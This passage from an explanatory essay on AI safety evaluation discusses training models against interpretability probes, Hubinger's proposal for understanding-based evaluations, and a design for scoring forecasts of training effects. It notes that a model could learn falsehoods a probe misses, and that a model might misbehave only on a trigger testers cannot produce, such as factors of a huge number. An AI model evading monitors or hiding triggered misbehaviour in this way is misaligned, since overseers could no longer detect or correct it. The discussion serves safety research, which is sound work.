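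This is encouraging, but the model could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy fails to recognise. Researchers can check for this when studying hallucinations, because they can look up the facts. Checking would be much harder when studying something like an intention to deceive, where the probe may be the best evidence they have.

A tool used in training may also lose its value as an independent test. Goodfire suggests using tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training, and keeping slower and more expressive ones, such as activation oracles, for the final test. If each kind of tool misses 10% of faults, only 1% of faults escape both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both tools miss the same faults. Goodfire accepts that many interpretability tools depend on some of the same assumptions about how models represent information, which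 limits how independent they can be.

The tools also need updating during training, because features drift and a probe or autoencoder fitted at one checkpoint works less well at later ones. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which poor data caused permanent deficits when it was used early in training, but not when it was used later. A developer who notices a problem late may therefore be unable to fix it by continuing with better data, and may have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

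### Requiring developers to show understanding

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger, who later led the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, welcomed behavioural tests of what models can do but doubted that such tests could eventually show whether a model's aims are acceptable. He proposed that developers should also have to demonstrate that they understand their models. An evaluator would examine their reasons for believing they know how a model will behave, and the standard would become stricter as models became more capable.

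At present, a developer can release a model because nobody has found a serious fault in it. Hubinger's proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, which would also have to explain why it expects no serious faults.

It is hard to measure how well developers understand their model. One obvious way is to ask them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then check. Hubinger saw the appeal of this test but objected that evaluators can check predictions only in situations they can create, and the ability to predict those may not carry over to the situation that matters most. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees something that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. A developer could correctly predict thousands of ordinary replies and still be unable to predict this misbehaviour.

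Given this objection, a developer can't establish that a model is safe just by passing a prediction test. But if it can't predict whether its next training run will make a model flatter users more, it has little basis for claiming to know that the same run won't make the model dangerous.

### A fair test of forecasts

In 1862, Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that a moth with a long enough tongue must exist to pollinate it. Biderman and colleagues recount that naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. If Darwin had seen the moth first and then used the flower to explain its tongue, that would have been a much easier test of his theory.

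A fair test of pre-training forecasts would similarly require forecasters to lodge written predictions with a third party before training began. Someone other than the forecasters would first choose the starting models, datasets and training settings. The datasets would have to be new, because a language model used as a forecaster may have read about emergent misalignment or the owl experiments. Some datasets should have no unusual effects, since otherwise a forecaster could do well by always predicting a surprise.

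Each prediction should be a probability, such as a 70% chance that flattery will rise by more than five percentage points. The organisers would train several models on each dataset, differing only in their random seeds, to check whether the forecasters had correctly judged how much results vary by chance. Forecasters should also list any changes they expect beyond those they were asked about, and lose marks for those that don't appear, so that they can't anticipate every surprise just by writing a long list.

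One common way to score a probability *q* is the Brier score, (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If flattery rises, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. For rare disasters, this score is too lenient. If a serious failure occurs, a forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of one in a million scores 1.00. A logarithmic score, −ln *q*, gives these forecasts 4.6 and 13.8, so it penalises false reassurance much more heavily.

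The forecasts also have to beat simple alternatives:

| Alternative | What a better forecast would show |
|---|---|
| Predict no change | The method can tell that training has some effect |
| Predict the average change in earlier runs | It can distinguish this dataset from others |
| Ask a language model to read the data | It finds something that the text does not reveal to such a reader |
| Put some examples in the starting model's prompt | It captures an effect of training that the prompt does not produce |
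| Make a short trial run with the same amount of compute | It is worth using instead of simply starting to train |

A comparison of forecasting with a trial run should include the cost of any earlier runs the forecasting method needed, though a developer can spread that cost over many later forecasts.

Researchers could run such a test now with small models. A few hundred runs would be enough to rank the methods on common changes such as flattery. Researchers would learn much less about failures that occur in one run in 1,000, because most tests of that size would contain no example.
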